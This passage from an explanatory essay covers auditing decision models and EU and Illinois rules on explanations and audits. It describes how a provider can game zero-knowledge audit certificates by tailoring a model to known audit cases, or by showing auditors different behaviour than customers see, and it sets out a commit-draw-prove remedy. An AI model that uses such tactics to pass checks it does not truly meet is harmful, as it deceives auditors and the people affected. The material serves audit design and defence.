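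The proof is valid, but it covers only the cases the auditor tested. An insurer that saw those cases before committing to a model can prepare one that answers them correctly and gives everyone else whatever answers the insurer wants. The commitment doesn't prevent this, because it only guarantees that customers get the same model the auditor tested.

Luck and colleagues tried this on six public datasets, including the German credit data and the Florida reoffending records. Most of the audit sets contained 1,000 cases. A certified model could be over 99% accurate on the audit set and under 30% accurate on new cases from the same population. On three of the datasets, they also produced models that gave men and women favourable decisions at almost the same rate in the audit, but once in use, at rates that differed by close to the maximum possible. The attacks still had an effect when the provider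 knew only a small part of the audit set.

A proof of training would not expose the manipulation, because the provider chooses the training data. A standard statistical test comparing the averages of the training data and the audit data usually found no difference. Luck and colleagues think other tests are unlikely to do better but leave the question open.

Their formal results cover decision trees, and they describe the evidence for neural networks as preliminary. The 70-point gap is one that a provider can create deliberately, so it doesn't estimate how far ordinary certificates are wrong, but a certificate is meant to protect against this kind of provider.

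Luck and colleagues then reviewed nine published schemes and found six at least partly exposed to the attack. Three of these had no protection. The other three did not specify clearly when the provider would see the audit cases, but suggested using public datasets, which a provider could download beforehand. Of the three schemes that resisted the attack, two keep checking the model while customers use it. Even the resistant schemes provide guarantees only for the cases that somebody has checked, not for future ones. They stress that the cryptography in all nine schemes is sound, but the property it proves is usually not the one an auditor wants to establish.

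### Commit, draw, prove

The remedy is to do the same things in a different order:

1. The provider commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws fresh cases at random and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider proves that the committed model passes the test on those cases.

The lender cannot change the model after seeing the cases, so the cases are independent of the model and the inequality applies. With 10,000 cases and an acceptable error rate of 5%, a lender whose model is wrong more than 9% of the time has less than one chance in 1,000 of passing, apart from a negligible chance of breaking the cryptography. This holds however the lender produced the model, even if it made up all its training data. An honest lender whose model has an error rate of 5% or less has less than one chance in 1,000 of failing.

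The order of the steps matters more than the cryptography, because an auditor who held a sealed copy of the model could run the fresh cases on it and get the same statistical guarantee. But the lender would then have to trust the auditor with its weights, which the zero-knowledge proof avoids.

The main drawback is that the auditor can use each set of cases only once, because the provider knows them after the audit and could tailor its next model to them. Public benchmarks are unsuitable because providers already know the cases. Luck and colleagues suggest collecting new cases regularly, auditing continuously on customers' own cases, or hiding the cases from the provider during the audit. Hiding them would require secure multiparty computation, in which two parties compute a result together without showing each other their data. The protocol also doesn't readily cover properties that nobody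 measures on an audit set, such as whether training protected the privacy of the people in the data.

For a small model, proving 10,000 cases would take about 40 minutes at the speed of Yadav and colleagues' LIME proofs. For the large language model that Solberg tested, proving 10,000 runs of 4,096 tokens each would cost about $640 and keep one GPU busy for nearly 11 days. That is a modest amount of money and time for an annual audit, though it would be a lot for a single answer.

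### How much the auditor can see

In the protocol above, the auditor learns only whether the model passed. Most audits give the auditor more access. With *black-box* access, the auditor can send inputs to the model and see its outputs. *White-box* access adds the weights and the internal calculations. *On-site* access lets the auditor examine the provider's records and systems and question its staff.

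*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it produces concrete evidence about the system being audited. Black-box access works for any kind of model, lets the auditor try new inputs, and carries fewer risks than stronger forms of access. But a provider can give auditors and customers different answers, so the paper goes too far in describing the results as "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice.

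*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. For example, if the lender's promotional code is a string of eight letters, an auditor without the weights would have to guess it from about 209 billion possibilities. Even with the weights, nobody can simply read such a rule off a large neural network, but an auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, which is far more efficient than guessing.

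The two papers are compatible, since one describes a minimum and the other argues that it is not enough. But neither outputs nor weights show what the provider did before the audit. If a lender had tried several background groups for SHAP and kept the most convenient one, only its internal records might show this.

The July 2026 amendments to the EU's AI Act, published on EUR-Lex, allow the European Commission's AI Office to enter a company's premises, copy its records, and ask staff to explain them. The office can also order the company to provide access to its AI systems, and can appoint independent auditors. These powers cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and those in very large online platforms and search engines. Certain systems from financial institutions are exempt, so our lender would probably answer to a national authority instead.

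| Access | What the auditor could find at the lender | What the lender could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The error rate, and different treatment of similar applicants | A rule that depends on a secret code |
| White-box | The weight on the code | Which model customers get, and how the lender chose its explanations |
| On-site | Logs of real decisions, and discarded models and settings | Anything it never recorded or has deleted |

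### Using explanations to decide where to test

Bordt and colleagues advise testing decisions directly. Explanations can still help an examiner choose which decisions to test.

Suppose the explanations for a first batch of applicants suggest that a lender's model treats income differently for the self-employed. The auditor can then sample 10,000 self-employed applicants instead of the 400 or so in a general sample, which reduces the margin for that group from nearly 10 points to 2. If the explanation was unfaithful, the auditor has wasted some effort, but the error rate is still correct because it comes from counting the model's mistakes.

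A dishonest provider could use its explanations to direct the auditor's attention away from problems, so the auditor should also keep testing a purely random sample. The auditor should use new cases for follow-up tests, because a group that did badly in the first batch may have done so by chance. The risk of a misleading result also grows with the number of groups. If the auditor tests 50 groups, and each result has at most a 0.1% chance of being misleading, the chance that at least one is misleading could be as high as 5%.

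An auditor can also test explanations whose claims are clearly true or false. Suppose each refusal letter states a change that would have secured the loan. The auditor could draw 10,000 letters at random, make the stated changes to the applications, run the committed model again and count how many applicants would still be refused. This would put a limit on the share of false letters, with the same margin as before. The test would not reveal cherry-picking among true statements, and it would be harder to do for Shapley values because they depend on the background group.

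### A ten-euro phone contract

The EU's leading judgment on explanations is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The agency told her little more than that it had given certain facts about her equal weight, and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest.

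The information CK did receive suggested that her credit standing was very good. The Austrian court handling the case saw this as a clear sign that the information did not match the real assessment. Its expert proposed that the agency give her the data it had used, the formula, the value it assigned to each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The Austrian court asked the Court of Justice whether the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, required this much disclosure.

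The Court held that people subject to such decisions have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complicated formula is not enough. A counterfactual explanation, which tells the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result, may be enough. If the company thinks the information includes trade secrets, it must give them to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

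The words "actually applied" amount to a legal duty to explain decisions faithfully. A lender that secretly penalised one district and explained its refusals with an invented formula would breach this duty, but the duty is hard to enforce. CK had grounds for suspicion because the agency's account was favourable and the decision was not. A more careful agency would have made its account match the decision, and the Court did not require the agency to give CK the list of other people's scores, which might have exposed a false explanation. In practice, the authority or court that can see the protected information would have to check the explanation.

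The judgment does not cover reliability, so the agency could comply fully by explaining a score that wrongly predicts default half the time. A separate part of the same right of access lets people check whether the personal data behind the decision are correct, but checking the data would not reveal a bad formula.

### When does Article 86 apply?

Article 86 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, requires an explanation to cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It does not require the explanation to include the system's error rate.

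It is not entirely clear when this right takes effect. The July 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems such as credit scoring, including the rules for classifying them, but did not postpone Article 86. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that this covers the provisions the amendments did not postpone. Article 86 has therefore formally applied since August 2026, but it depends on a classification that does not apply until December 2027. The text does not resolve this, so a refused applicant who relied on Article 86 today could expect the lender to dispute whether it applies yet.

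Another provision could delay the right to an explanation further. For high-risk systems already in service when the classification rules take effect, the Act applies to operators only if the design later changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. On a plain reading, a private lender that kept its old formula might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86.

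Lawyers and consumer groups also disagree about how much the right will achieve. According to an analysis published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the right may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already contains an equivalent one. However, the GDPR right in CK's case concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, while the wording of Article 86 also covers a loan officer who decides on the basis of a model's score. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. To do so, a person who suspects that the model itself is bad would probably also need some evidence about its performance.

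### Duties to provide evidence

The AI Act requires evidence of performance in its rules for high-risk systems, not in Article 86. Providers must develop these systems with training and testing data that meet set quality criteria, and the systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Providers must also write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance to the authorities. The Act does not set a maximum error rate for a credit model or require anything like the commit-sample-prove order, so a provider could satisfy itself that its model is accurate enough with a test set it has used many times.

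Illinois has gone further in requiring outside checks, though for a different purpose. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year from 1 January 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the similar laws in California and New York do not require such audits. Cooley (2026) sees the requirement as a possible next phase of regulation, in which companies no longer report on their own compliance without an outside check.

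The audit duty applies only to the largest developers, those that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and have more than $500 million in annual revenue (Cooley). The law mainly addresses catastrophic risks rather than credit decisions, and developers must publish and follow a framework for managing those risks (DLA Piper, 2026). An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer had complied in full without measuring how often its model gives wrong answers to ordinary questions.

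| Duty | What the organisation must provide | Who receives or checks it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR right of access | An explanation of the procedure actually applied | The person affected | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements | The person affected | August 2026 on paper, perhaps December 2027 in practice |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Evidence about data, testing and accuracy | Authorities | December 2027 for credit scoring |
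| Illinois audits | Evidence of compliance with safety duties | An independent auditor | January 2028 |

The US duty to give rejected borrowers accurate reasons is also a duty to explain. Under all these rules, the people affected receive explanations, while any evidence goes to authorities and auditors. The applicant the lender refused can ask how their debt counted against them, but none of these rules requires anyone to tell them that the formula had recently been wrong about 45% of the applicants in their town.
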